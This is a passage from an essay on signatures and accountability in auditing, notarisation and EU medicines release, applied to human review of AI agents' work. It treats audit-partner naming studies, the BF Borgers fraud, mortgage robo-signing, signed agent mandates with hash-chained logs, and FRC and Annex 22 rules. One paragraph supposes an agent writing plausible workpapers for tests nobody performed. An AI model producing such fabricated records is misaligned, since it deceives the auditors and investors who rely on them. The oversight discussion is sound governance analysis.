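After the signature rule, discretionary accruals fell, fewer companies narrowly met an earnings threshold, and auditors stated objections in more of their reports. Fees also rose. Carcello and Li also compared British companies with companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe. In a test with 2,104 observations, accruals fell by 0.041 more in Britain, or about 4% of a company's assets. That is surprisingly large, since the average in the later American sample was only about 10%. The comparison spans the financial crisis, and it controls only for effects of the crisis that British and foreign companies shared. But Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information*, also found an improvement in Britain, in the information available to financial analysts, and traced part of it to better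 audits.

The Netherlands had no tradition of partner signatures before it introduced them under a European Union mandate. Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, compared Dutch audits before and after the change, and then with British audits, since Britain did not make the same change at the same time. Across several measures and several ways of choosing the sample, they detected no substantial change in audit quality. They also tested the study's statistical power, its ability to detect an effect, and the results suggested that an economically significant effect was unlikely.

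The measured effect of the American rule depends heavily on the method. *Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) reported better audits, higher fees and shorter delays in the rule's first year. In the draft that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, Burke and colleagues compared the same companies from one year to the next, without a control group. Cunningham and colleagues first did much the same with 3,185 companies (somewhat more or fewer for other measures) whose audit reports came out between 31 January and 29 June 2017, and found that accruals fell a little and fees rose.

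They then looked for the same change in two control groups of companies that the rule should not have affected. The first was large companies that had already named the partner at their annual meeting and kept the recording or transcript online. They found 167 of these for the 2016 meetings by searching the websites of companies in the S&P 1500 share index. The second was companies whose audit reports came out in the seven months before the rule took effect. The table gives the estimated change under each comparison, and lower is better in the first three rows.

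| Measure | Before and after only | Against companies that had already named the partner | Against companies that reported just before the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary accruals, as a share of assets | −0.005 | −0.003 | 0.000 |
| Score for the likelihood of a misstatement | −0.045 | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| Apparently wrong opinions on internal controls | 0.015 | 0.017 | −0.019 |
| Audit fees, as a logarithm | 0.038 | 0.046 | −0.009 |

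All four changes in the simple comparison were statistically significant, including an apparent worsening in opinions on internal controls. With control groups, the only significant result in the table is a fee increase of about 4% relative to companies that had already named their partners. Comparisons with a third control group, made up of British companies, showed no significant results.

The estimates also make a large effect very unlikely. In the comparison with companies that had already named their partners, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on accruals runs from −0.019 to 0.014, which excludes an improvement as large as the 0.041 found in Britain.

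Cunningham and colleagues did find two hints of a benefit. Companies recognised bad news in their earnings sooner, the only one of nine quality measures to improve against both control groups. Accruals also fell more at companies with serious weaknesses in their internal controls, by 0.091 or 0.071 depending on the control group. But this was one of about 80 tests of whether the effect varied with company size, the auditor's tenure and other characteristics. Nine were significant at the 10% level, and chance alone would produce about eight. The result for weak controls is stronger than the rest, though, and makes sense, because a more careful auditor would find more to correct at those companies.

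*The Effect of an Auditor Identity Disclosure Requirement on Audit Quality* (Blay, Gooden and colleagues, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants in an audit market worked under one of three conditions: no identification, disclosure of the auditor's identity, or disclosure plus a signature. Disclosure reduced misreporting, and in a regression analysis the signature reduced it further. The effect came from participants who had scored higher on sensitivity to social norms in a questionnaire beforehand. If that holds outside the laboratory, a signature mostly improves the work of people who already care what others think of them.

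### Why the results differ

Dutch partners signed their audit opinions, but their audits did not measurably improve. This counts against the simplest explanation of the evidence, which is that audits improve when the partner signs the opinion rather than just being named on a form. That explanation does fit the British, American and laboratory results, and it is what one would expect from the PCAOB's original proposal.

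A better explanation may be that some partners already faced more legal and regulatory pressure than others. American partners could face PCAOB sanctions and investor lawsuits long before Rule 3211. Britain does not allow class actions, so British partners probably had less to fear from the courts and more room to respond to new pressure. The laboratory participants had no firm or inspector watching them, so being identified was a larger part of what they had at stake. This does not clearly explain the Dutch result, and it would be unwise to expect a complete explanation from so few countries.

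Audit firms also discipline partners privately. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *Consequences of Low-Quality Audits for Engagement Partners*, studied American firms when partners' names were still secret. When a company had to restate its accounts, its audit firm tended to replace the partner, both there and at the partner's other clients. Firms with poor systems for managing partners left weak partners in place, especially those who brought in large fees. So naming partners publicly may be most useful where firms have failed to discipline them.

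This limits what we can learn about agents from the naming studies. In every country, the firm already knew who the partner was, and the partner could already lose money or a career over a bad audit. The rules made the partner's identity more visible. In the checking inequality, they raised p from a level that was probably already high. None of the studies compares work that someone is accountable for with work that no one is, which is the comparison that matters if the alternative to a signer is an agent's unsigned output. The studies are more relevant to a company that already has an accountable reviewer and hopes to improve the reviews by printing the reviewer's name, though such a company should not expect much improvement.

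Most of this evidence also covers only the first year or so. Names could become more useful as they accumulate, because investors can then look up a partner's record. In an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, people were less willing to invest in a company when its audit partner was linked to a restatement elsewhere. But real investors seem to have largely ignored the names at first. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024), early studies found no significant market reaction when the PCAOB published the forms.

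Exposure can also change behaviour without improving the work. The Netherlands introduced a clawback, which puts a partner's pay at risk after a bad audit. *Three essays on institutional conditions that enable audit quality* (2024), an Amsterdam dissertation, found that partners mainly responded by reducing their own risk, with little evidence of better audits. *What's in a Name? Reputation and Monitoring in the Audit Market* presents an economic model in which naming one partner weakens the other partners' reason to monitor that person, because they no longer share the reputation at stake. A company that puts one employee's name on everything its agents produce could have the same problem.

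### BF Borgers

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged the audit firm BF Borgers and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with massive fraud in May 2024. The case covered audits and reviews in more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023. The SEC found that at least 75% of the filings by 369 of the firm's clients included audits or reviews that did not meet the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). In more than 500 filings, the firm falsely stated in its signed reports that its audits had met those standards.

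An auditor's workpapers record what the audit team did and found. On Borgers's instructions, staff copied the workpapers from a client's previous audit, changed the dates and passed them off as new. The copies described planning meetings that never took place. They also recorded approvals by Borgers and a second reviewer, whose agreement a firm needs before it can issue a report.

Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC permanently bans BF Borgers and its owner Benjamin Borgers* describes how BF Borgers faked approvals as well as meetings. Its audit software let each person sign off on a workpaper electronically. Borgers gave one staff member several usernames, and that person signed as the junior auditor, the partner and the second reviewer, all within seconds.

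The problem arose even though the responsible partner could be identified. Firms had been required to name the lead partner since 2017, and the SEC's *Staff Statement on Issuer Disclosure and Reporting Obligations* (2024) calls Borgers the firm's sole audit partner. Inspectors also had plenty of warning, having found deficiencies in eight of the nine audits they reviewed in 2019 and in all eleven they reviewed in 2022. In their 2021 inspection, they noted that one partner was responsible for 147 audits of public companies in a year. A partner who worked 250 days that year would have had 1.7 days for each audit.

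The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, and both accepted permanent suspensions from practising before the SEC, without admitting or denying its findings. But Borgers had already been signing audit reports for years, and the investors who relied on those reports could not have told them apart from honest ones by reading them.

This was an extreme case, and most overworked partners do not invent meetings, but the workload was not unique. Bloomberg Law's *BF Borgers Collapse Reveals Uncomfortable Truth About Accounting* reports that one partner at another firm, Marcum, oversaw 75 public clients and one reviewer had 118. A simple count of signatures per signer would have flagged all of these people without anyone opening a workpaper, and would be just as easy to keep for people who approve agents' work.

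Agents would make the same fraud harder to spot in one respect. Copied workpapers are easy to recognise when someone compares one year's with another's, but an agent could write new, plausible ones for every client, describing tests that nobody had done. An inspector would have to check with the bank or the client to find out whether the tests had taken place.

### Who must review an agent's audit work

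The FRC published its guidance on generative and agentic AI on 30 March 2026. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) calls it the first from any audit regulator in the world. In its 2025 guidance on AI in audit, the FRC explained what documentation it expected firms to keep when they develop AI tools, according to Kingsley Napley's *Navigating Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The regulator's position is that people remain accountable for the quality of an audit, as Hinks reports in *Auditors warned they remain accountable despite use of AI* (2026).

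Under the guidance, reviewers must be competent to spot what could be wrong with the particular output. Knowledge of accounting and auditing is enough for some tasks, but for others the firm may need a specialist. Reviewers should also understand automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook its errors.

The FRC suggests that reviewers form an independent view of some or all of the output. An auditor checking an AI summary might read the source document, and one checking an AI-generated list of risks might draw up their own list. It would be sensible to draw up that list before looking at the AI's, since it is hard to think of what is missing after seeing a finished list.

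The guidance also describes control points, where an agent stops before finishing its work so that a person can review an intermediate result, authorise an action or choose what happens next. An engineer might divide an overnight design job into similar stages to keep responsible charge of it. Engineers need such stages to be able to seal the work, whereas the FRC leaves the number and position of the stops to the firm's professional judgement.

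The amount of review can also vary. Before using a tool, firms often certify it for a particular kind of task by testing its output on ordinary and unusual cases. If it does consistently well and staff know how to use it, FRC accepts less extensive review of its output. A firm may even tolerate more errors from an AI tool than from another method, provided that the expected risk of missing a material misstatement is lower overall. Auditors already treat a client's controls this way, and the approach is reasonable as long as the tests resemble the real work. However, the auditor who signs is then relying partly on a technical team's tests, which cover only a sample of cases. FRC lists updates to the tool and materially different uses among the reasons to certify it again.

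One of the FRC's worked examples is a tool that summarises a company's board minutes so that auditors can concentrate on the most relevant parts. The tool labels each passage, summarises each meeting, looks for themes across the year, and combines the results into a summary that cites the labelled passages. The auditor records on the audit file that AI helped to focus the review and how its output affected the rest of the work.

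The citations make some checks much faster. An auditor can click through to a passage and see in a minute whether the tool invented or distorted something. But if the tool leaves out a discussion of a lawsuit, the auditor could check every citation in the summary, find them all accurate, and still miss the lawsuit. The hypothetical firm tries to prevent omissions by telling the model to include anything it is unsure about and by testing the tool beforehand. To be sure that the summary of a particular set of minutes left out nothing important, the auditor would have to read the minutes.

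## The notary's seal, which proves who signed and not what is true

An American notary can properly notarise a document without reading it. The notary vouches only for what happened when somebody else signed, whereas engineers and auditors vouch for the contents of what they sign. This makes notarisation quick and cheap, but also easy to mistake for a check of the document's contents.

The rules vary by state. The Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts* (2018), a model for state laws, requires the signer to appear before the notary in person or, under an amendment made that year, by live video. The notary must either know the signer personally, see a passport, driving licence or similar government document, or have a witness swear to the signer's identity. A notary who doubts that the signer is competent or willing can refuse, but has no duty to investigate.

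Notaries cannot notarise a document in which they or their spouses have a direct interest, but they can notarise their employer's paperwork because the commission does not count a salary as a direct interest. The model law lets each state decide whether notaries must keep a journal of what they notarise, and Pennsylvania requires one.

### Acknowledgment and jurat

In an acknowledgment, the signer declares to the notary that the signature is theirs and that they signed for the purpose stated in the document. They can sign the day before, as long as they appear before the notary to make this declaration. Someone who signs for a company also declares that they had the authority to sign. Deeds usually carry acknowledgments. A deed transfers a house because the owner chose to transfer it, so the buyer mainly needs to know that the owner signed it.

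In a jurat, which the commission calls a verification on oath, the signer swears before the notary that the statements in the document are true. Affidavits, written statements that courts accept as evidence, carry jurats. A signer who knowingly lies can be prosecuted for perjury, so the oath raises L, the signer's possible loss in the checking inequality. The notary still does not check the statements.

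Notaries in France, Germany, Italy and most other civil-law countries do a very different job. They are trained lawyers who hold public office. For a house sale, a civil-law notary typically drafts the deed, checks the land register, explains the consequences to both sides, and must refuse to notarise an unlawful transaction. A careless notary can owe damages. The deed carries special weight in court, and a creditor can often enforce it without suing first. The American model law forbids notaries to draft legal documents or give legal advice unless they are also lawyers.

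Even a civil-law notary does not vouch for every fact in a deed. If the seller states that the roof doesn't leak, the notary records the statement but does not inspect the roof.

### Ten thousand documents a month

At the end of 2010, American lenders were foreclosing on 2.4 million mortgages. In 23 states they generally needed a court judgment to take a home. If the homeowner did not contest the case, the judge could decide it without a trial, usually based on an affidavit from the servicer, the company that collected the loan payments. Robo-signing meant signing these affidavits and similar documents without checking them.

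The best-known robo-signer was Jeffrey Stephan, a team leader at the servicer GMAC Mortgage. In the *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2009), from a Florida case, he estimated that his team brought him 10,000 documents a month, a mixture of affidavits, deeds and transfers of mortgages. A month of 160 working hours has 9,600 minutes, so he had

9,600 ÷ 10,000 = 0.96 minutes

or about 58 seconds for each document, if he did nothing else.

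Six months later, in the *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), from a case in Maine, he put the volume at 6,000 to 8,000 a month, with about 400 new requests a day. He also said that each affidavit for a foreclosure judgment took him five to ten minutes. At five minutes each, he could have signed 96 in an eight-hour day. Both statements could be true only if these affidavits made up less than a quarter of the 400 documents and he spent almost no time on the rest. At ten minutes each, 10,000 documents a month would have required about ten full-time signers.

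Outside lawyers drafted the affidavits and filled in the figures. Stephan's staff printed them and stamped his name on them. By his account in the Maine case, he then compared the main figures with GMAC's computer system "in general terms", looked at the borrower's name, and checked that he had authority to sign for the company. He did not read every paragraph or inspect the exhibits, although the affidavit in that case included a sworn statement that a true copy of the loan note was attached. He did not know how payments got into the computer system or how GMAC kept its records accurate.

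In Florida, Stephan had agreed that he took it at face value that his team had checked the documents. But the team didn't verify the information either, and relied on the lawyers to get it right. A judge who relied on Stephan was therefore relying on the lawyers who were asking for the judgment.

Stephan was not paid per document, and he believed he was following GMAC's policy. He had trained for the job for three days beside another team leader, with no written materials. But he knew that judges relied on the affidavits.

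About six notaries worked in his department, and he said in Florida that some members of his own team notarised his documents. They were not present when he signed. He also said there that he took the papers to a notary himself and waited, but that notarisation commonly happened a day later. In the later deposition, he said that his staff took the papers and that he did not appear before the notary. When shown a transfer he had signed in March 2009, he first read his own date as the 5th, then decided it had to be the 3rd because the notary had notarised it on the 4th.

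### Which promise failed

The HUD Office of Inspector General, the US housing department's watchdog, investigated GMAC's parent company. Its report, *Ally Financial, Incorporated Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), found that both promises had been broken: Stephan had certified personal knowledge he did not have, and notaries had routinely notarised documents without witnessing the signatures.

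The false claim of knowledge did more damage to the evidence than the defective notarization. Nobody seems to have doubted that Stephan signed the affidavits, but they claimed knowledge he lacked, and that would still have been true if a notary had put him under oath every time. If he had checked every loan file but skipped the notary, the judge would have had good information with a defective certificate attached.

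Proper notarisation might still have helped by slowing him down. If all 10,000 documents had needed a notary and each appearance had taken one minute, the appearances alone would have filled his month. GMAC would have had to hire more signers, who might have had time to read the documents.

Other cases involved forgery, which notaries are there to prevent. Liddell and Liddell (2013) report in *Robo Signers* that Missouri charged DocX, which processed foreclosure documents, and its founder with forgery. A notary who insists on seeing the signer and some identification makes forgery much harder.

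An affidavit can also be accurate even though the signer has not checked it. American bank regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files from 14 servicers for the *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS, 2011). Signers often had not checked the documents, and most servicers had improper notary practices. But the borrowers in these files were seriously behind on their loans, and the regulators found only a limited number of foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy. They cautioned that the sample was too small for a reliable estimate, and they did not fully analyse each loan's payment history.

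Thomas Cox, the volunteer lawyer who questioned Stephan for the Maine case, disputed the industry's claim that the defects were technical. He told Congress in *Foreclosed Justice* (Cox, 2010) that the facts in many affidavits were untrue, and described a recent case in which GMAC had certified that it owned a loan that belonged to Freddie Mac. He estimated that judges refused more than 75% of servicers' requests for judgment without trial when his project or its partner defended the homeowner. His figure is compatible with the regulators' findings because it covers only contested cases, and a refusal does not show that the homeowner owed nothing.

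Cox also said that fewer than 6% of the Maine homeowners who needed legal help could get it. This kept the chance of tracing an error to the signer (p in the checking inequality) very low. A Florida court had already sanctioned GMAC over a similar affidavit in 2006, and according to Cox, the company ignored its own lawyer's instruction to fix the problem.

### The sanctions and the settlement

The Maine case concerned Nicolle Bradbury's $82,000 mortgage. Mainebiz's *Ruling finds mortgage co. in bad faith* reports that on 24 September 2010 a judge found that Stephan had signed in bad faith and ordered Fannie Mae, which had brought the case, to pay some of Bradbury's legal fees. According to Justia's *Federal Nat'l Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury*, the trial court also dismissed the foreclosure without barring Fannie Mae from bringing it again, and Maine's highest court upheld the trial court's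 refusal to hold GMAC in contempt.

On the day of the ruling, GMAC's parent, by then called Ally Financial, said it was suspending evictions in the 23 states. In 2012, Ally and four larger servicers settled with the federal government and 49 state attorneys general. The Justice Department's *$25 Billion Mortgage Servicing Agreement Filed in Federal Court* describes $20 billion in relief for borrowers and $5 billion in cash, about $1.5 billion of it for people who had lost their homes. Ally's share was $310 million, according to HUD's *Fact Sheet*. These sums do not measure the harm from false signatures, because the settlement covered many abuses besides robo-signing. The servicers also agreed to new standards for handling foreclosures, with penalties of up to $1 million for a violation and $5 million for some repeat violations.

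The housing department's watchdog referred the notary violations to Pennsylvania. It had tried to interview the employees who signed affidavits, but Ally's lawyers refused, and the employees' own lawyers then objected that their clients might incriminate themselves.

### Digital signatures on agents' mandates and logs

A digital signature uses two matched keys, one secret and one public. The signer's software computes a hash, a short string that works as a fingerprint of the file, and signs it with the secret key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the matching secret key signed exactly this file. If somebody changes a single comma, the hash changes and the check fails. A certificate from a trusted organisation links the public key to a named person.

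A digital signature protects the document better than a notary's stamp on the last page, which does not stop someone from replacing page three. But the signature identifies a key, and nobody watches the person use it. A colleague or an agent with access to the key can produce the same signature, and no notary is there to notice if the signer seems confused or under pressure.

In *Mandato*, Racioppi (2026) proposes using such signatures to control what agents do. A person or company signs a mandate that lists the tools an agent may use, the limits on each, and the mandate's start and end dates. Software between the agent and its tools checks every request against the mandate, then allows it, blocks it, or holds it until a human confirms. No language model takes part in these decisions. An agent can pass its authority on to another agent if the mandate allows this, but cannot widen that authority.

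The software also records each decision in a log, where every entry carries a hash computed from its own contents and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the i-th record, hᵢ is its hash, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. If somebody alters record 40, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. The operator could recompute them all, so an outside service regularly timestamps the log, which fixes its contents up to that point. Racioppi acknowledges that an operator could still suppress entries since the last timestamp. If the tools accept requests only through this software, the log should also be complete, which would prevent the unlogged payments that can spoil an auditor's sample. Mandato is still under construction, and Racioppi describes a plan for testing it but reports no results.

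Suppose a finance manager signs a mandate that lets an agent pay approved suppliers up to $10,000 per invoice until the end of the year. The agent receives an invoice for $1,900, misreads it as $9,100 and requests the payment.

1. The software verifies the manager's signature. This shows that the manager authorised payments of this kind, but the manager has never seen the invoice.
2. It confirms that the supplier is on the list, that $9,100 is below the limit and that the mandate has not expired. All of this is true, so the payment goes through.
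3. It records a payment of $9,100, which is also true.
4. An auditor later recomputes the hashes and confirms that nobody has altered the record.

Every check succeeds, but the supplier is overpaid by $7,200 because nobody compared the payment with the invoice. Similarly, the signature on a retaining wall design would be valid even if the design assumed the wrong groundwater level. Racioppi acknowledges this limit, writing that "a permitted call can still be a bad idea."

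The manager could require human confirmation for every payment above $5,000. The log would then show that somebody using the approver's key had confirmed the $9,100 payment, but not that they had opened the invoice. The company could also make the approver sign a statement, much like a jurat, that they had compared the payment with the invoice. This would help somewhat, because a court or an employer could punish the approver for a false statement. But Stephan's affidavits contained statements of this kind, and he signed them anyway. Professionals whose duty is to judge the contents can also approve work in bulk.

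### When proof of origin is enough

Sometimes the main question is who authorised something. Jacob Dale of the electronic-signature company Docusign gives a hypothetical example in *Agentic AI and Public Records* (2026), a paper for NASS, the association of American secretaries of state. A business owner finds that an AI agent has replaced her company's officers in the state register without her approval. A change of officers is valid if the right person decided on it through the right procedure, so a record of who approved the filing could settle most of the dispute. The same is true of deeds, payment instructions and consent forms. Dale recommends tamper-evident logs for high-risk filings and would keep the human filer fully liable for the contents. The example is sound, though Docusign stands to gain from such rules.

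A signature can also show whether a file has changed since a competent person checked it. If an agent edits a file of drawings after an engineer has signed it, the signature check will fail, and the builder will know that this is not the version the engineer approved. Agents can change many files quickly, so this protection may matter more for their work than it did for paper drawings.

Timestamps can also expose careless approval, just as counting each signer's signatures would have flagged the overloaded audit partners. Stephan kept no log of what he signed, and the public learned how fast he signed only because homeowners' lawyers questioned him under oath.

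## The Qualified Person, who signs for a system as well as a batch

Like Jeffrey Stephan at GMAC, a QP signs statements about work that other people did, and knows about it mostly from records that others kept. EU medicines law explicitly allows this if the QP has good reason to trust the records. Anyone who signs for large amounts of agent work will also have to rely on other people's checks, so the law's conditions are relevant to them.

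Under the EU's 2001 directive, every licensed manufacturer of medicines must always have at least one Qualified Person (QP) available. A QP normally needs a degree of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a closely related subject. They also need two years' experience of testing medicines at a licensed manufacturer, though a six-year degree reduces this to six months. The coming reform moves these conditions into an annex. ECA, an organisation that trains pharmaceutical staff, writes in *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* that this brings no "real relief".

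The directive requires member states to enforce the QP's duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct. Besides suspension, a QP may face fines, prison or damages under national law, so the consequences of the same false certificate could be much more severe in one country than in another. QPs usually work for the company whose product they certify, and refusing a batch can cost that company a lot of money.

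### Three personal duties and 21 others

The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), sets out the detailed rules. The QP signs a batch certificate to certify that every manufacturing stage fully complied with GMP and with the medicine's marketing authorisation. The marketing authorisation is the licence to sell the medicine, and it specifies how and where the company makes it.

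The QP must personally ensure three things before the batch goes on sale:

1. The company's manufacturing licence permits the certification.
2. The company has met any extra requirements of national law.
3. The certification is in a register.

None of these is about the medicine itself. Whether the tablets contain the right drug falls under a list of 21 other points, which the QP must also ensure are met but may delegate to trained staff or outside companies. They include the source of the ingredients, audits of the factories, the completeness of the records, the test results, recent changes to the process, open investigations and complaints, and the safety features on the box.

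The QP can delegate everything that matters to the patient. Nobody could personally check all 21 points at several factories for every batch, and a rule requiring it would probably lead QPs to claim knowledge they didn't have, as Stephan did in his affidavits.

The Commission accepts that the Qualified Person (QP) must rely on the pharmaceutical quality system, meaning the company's procedures for making medicines properly and catching mistakes. But the QP should have "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded." One good audit is not enough, because the factory may have lost its best staff since then. QPs must also know in detail the steps they answer for, and be able to prove they have kept up with changes in the product and its manufacture.

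### A million paracetamol tablets

Suppose a company in Ireland makes a million paracetamol tablets. It buys the active substance from a factory in India, and a contractor in Portugal puts the tablets in blister packs.

The QP in Ireland may never have visited the Indian factory. An auditor, perhaps from an outside firm, has inspected it and written a report. The QP must make sure somebody has assessed and approved that report in writing. Before certifying the batch, the QP should know about any audit finding that could critically affect the product.

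In Ireland, operators weigh the paracetamol, mix it with the other ingredients and press the tablets. They record each step and their checks in a batch record. The QP or a delegate can see in the record that an operator wrote down 15 minutes of mixing, but neither of them was present for it.

The laboratory then tests a sample, because the tests destroy the tablets. Suppose that poor mixing has left one tablet in every 1,000 with far too much paracetamol. If the laboratory tests 30 tablets, the chance that it picks at least one of the bad ones is

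1 − 0.999^30 ≈ 0.03

or about 3%. The laboratory would almost certainly pass a batch with about 1,000 dangerous tablets in it.

The QP's main protection against this is process validation. Before selling any tablets, the company ran the process several times, took many more samples than usual, and showed that mixing for 15 minutes at a set speed spreads the drug evenly. From then on, the batch record only has to show that the operators mixed each batch the same way.

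In Portugal, the contractor's own QP signs a confirmation that the packing followed GMP and the companies' written agreement, and takes responsibility for the packing. The companies must also have agreed in writing who will assess the effect of anything that goes wrong.

The QP in Ireland then certifies the batch and enters it in the register, which inspectors can consult for at least five years. Until the batch is certified, the tablets must stay at the factory or in quarantine at another approved site. The Commission says these controls are meant partly to make the QPs involved easy to identify if the company has to recall the batch. This raises p, the chance in the checking inequality that somebody traces an error to the signer.

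| Fact about the batch | What the QP has to go on | Who observed it |
|---|---|---|
| The Indian factory follows GMP | An approved audit report | The auditor, during the visit |
| The mixing lasted 15 minutes | The batch record | The operator |
| Fifteen minutes is long enough | The validation report | The staff who ran the trial batches, perhaps years ago |
| The tablets contain the right dose | Test results for a sample | The laboratory analyst |
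| The packing followed the rules | A signed confirmation | The contractor's staff, whose records its own QP relied on |
| The certification is in the register | The entry | The QP |

The QP saw only the last of these facts directly. An engineer who knew this little about a design firsthand could not claim responsible charge of it. The tablets are different because the company has made the same product in the same way many times, so evidence from earlier batches applies to this one. A retaining wall is usually a new design for a particular site, so the engineer has no earlier copies to rely on.

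The Commission allows less reliance when the finished tablets come from outside the EU. Unless the EU has a mutual recognition agreement or something similar with the exporting country, the QP must ensure that a laboratory in a member state tests the batch again. The tests must include measuring the amount of every active substance. The company may take the samples at the foreign factory, but only after a study shows that they represent the batch as it arrives. It must also keep testing, at random, some samples taken after import to justify its continued reliance on the foreign ones.

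### When a batch departs from the process

Suppose a dryer in the Irish factory runs a few degrees too hot for 20 minutes. This is a deviation, which means a departure from GMP or from the process in the marketing authorisation. The QP may still certify the batch if the deviation was unexpected and the ingredients, packaging and finished tablets meet their registered specifications.

The batch must pass its tests, but the company must also investigate thoroughly and correct the root cause, which might be a faulty temperature sensor. It must assess the possible effect on quality, safety and efficacy, and conclude that the effect is negligible. It should consider adding the batch to its stability programme, which tests whether medicines last until their expiry date, because heat damage might appear only months later. To keep drying at the higher temperature, the company may have to apply to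 change the marketing authorisation.

So the QP's signature means roughly that the company has shown that its process works, that staff followed it for this batch, and that somebody has explained every known exception. The QP vouches for this without repeating the work. Stephan also relied on a system, but nobody had shown him that it worked.

The QP is still exposed to exceptions that nobody recorded or took seriously enough. Sachin Bhandari, a consultant, describes such a case in *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (Pharmaceutical Online, November 2026). A European drug company had built an AI tool that read deviation reports and proposed a risk level for each. The quality team approved every classification, and each one looked reasonable.

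When the company compared several months of results by site, it found that the tool had rated every deviation at one site as medium or low. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. It gave a lower score when it did not find words such as "sterile". Some of the deviations should have been rated high risk.

A QP who relied on those ratings could have certified batches without knowing that a serious problem was still open, but Bhandari does not report that this happened. The people who approved the ratings one at a time had little chance of noticing the pattern. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it has not been trained on.

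### What an agent's reviewer could rely on

Process validation, change control, independent testing and audits make the QP's reliance defensible. A company that uses AI agents could have some version of each, but how good each one is depends heavily on the work.

An agent can be validated even though its output varies between runs. Tablets also vary in weight, and validation shows that the differences stay within limits. A company could run an agent on 300 test invoices and count the errors. If there were none, the error rate for similar invoices would be below about 1% by the auditors' rule of thumb. Validating an agent that writes feasibility reports is much harder, because experts may disagree about what counts as an error and each report covers a different subject.

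Change control means assessing a change to a process before relying on the process's output. The Irish company decides when to replace its mixer, but the supplier of an AI model decides when to update the model, and an update would make the test on 300 invoices out of date. Some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version, though usually only until the supplier retires it. The company's own changes need assessing too, because a new instruction or an extra tool can alter what an agent does.

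Independent testing gives the QP evidence that does not come from the operators who made the tablets. For an agent that pays invoices, the bank's records can provide such evidence. For a report, the company might have a second AI model review the first one's work, but two models can make the same mistake, especially if they come from the same supplier. A human expert working from the original documents would be more independent but much more expensive.

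Audits are probably the weakest of the four. A company can inspect its own instructions, permissions and logs, but few customers could send an auditor to see how a supplier trained its model. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) raises this problem in *Good manufacturing practice*, where its questions for a 2026 workshop include how manufacturers can still audit suppliers and see their changes when the AI runs in the cloud.

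Someone signing off on an agent that processes thousands of similar invoices on a fixed model could therefore have most of what a QP relies on. They would have very little of it if the agent wrote a different kind of report each week, on a model that changed without notice.

### Europe's draft rules on AI

*Annex 22* contains the EU's proposed rules for AI in medicines factories. PIC/S, an international organisation of medicines inspectorates, drafted the text with EMA's inspectors. The draft covers critical uses, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

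For these uses, the draft allows only static, deterministic models. A static model does not keep learning while in use, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input. The draft says that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications." It allows them in less critical work if qualified and trained staff take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

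An agent built on a large language model therefore could not decide whether to release a batch. It is less clear whether it could do what sounds like office work, such as summarising a batch record for the QP. If the QP relied on the summary to find deviations, an omission could put a bad batch on sale, so it would be safer to treat such a summary as critical.

In testing, the models the draft allows must perform at least as well as the process they replace, so a company must first find out how well its staff do the job. The test data must also be independent. Staff who have had access to it should not help to train the model, or in a small organisation should do so only alongside a colleague who has not seen it.

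The human role is most demanding when a person makes the decision with a model's advice and the company has tested the model less for that reason. The company must then document that person's responsibilities, keep records, and monitor their training and performance as it would for any other manual process. Depending on the risk, the person may have to check every output.

Bhandari reads this as a trade in which a company can test the model less if it tests the reviewer more. He thinks companies will find testing the reviewer harder, because most have much more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently. The trade is sensible if companies actually measure their reviewers. Manufacturers of injectable drugs already do something similar when they give staff vials with known defects and count how many the staff find.

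The exclusion of generative models is harder to defend as it stands. Determinism makes a test repeatable, but a deterministic model can still be wrong in the same way every time, for example by giving every packaging deviation a low score. It might also change its answer when someone rewords the question slightly. How often a model is wrong, and whether anyone would notice, seem to matter more than whether it gives the same answer to the same question.

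EMA is considering a change along these lines. In Cell & Gene's interview *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' working group, said the drafters would decide whether to assess models by their impact and the ways of reducing their risks, rather than by whether they are deterministic. The 2025 public consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and EMA found that they suggested support for allowing generative AI.

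EMA held the workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather evidence on this. It asked experts how to validate models whose output varies, how safeguards could stay effective after an update, and how much human oversight would still be needed. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and oversight would be enough. Batch release is probably one such decision, at least for now.

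Annex 22 was still a draft in November 2026. EMA had expected to finish it by the end of the year, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 as the publication date. The annex will matter outside Europe because companies that export medicines to the EU have to follow EU manufacturing rules wherever they are (PharmTech, 2026). According to ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, two employees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are in the drafting group.

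### Purolea Cosmetics Lab

Instead of a QP, American drug manufacturers must have a quality unit, which approves or rejects ingredients, procedures and finished products. In a small firm, the unit can be one person. Its members need suitable education, training or experience for their work, but the law does not require the specific degree a QP needs or make one named expert responsible for each batch.

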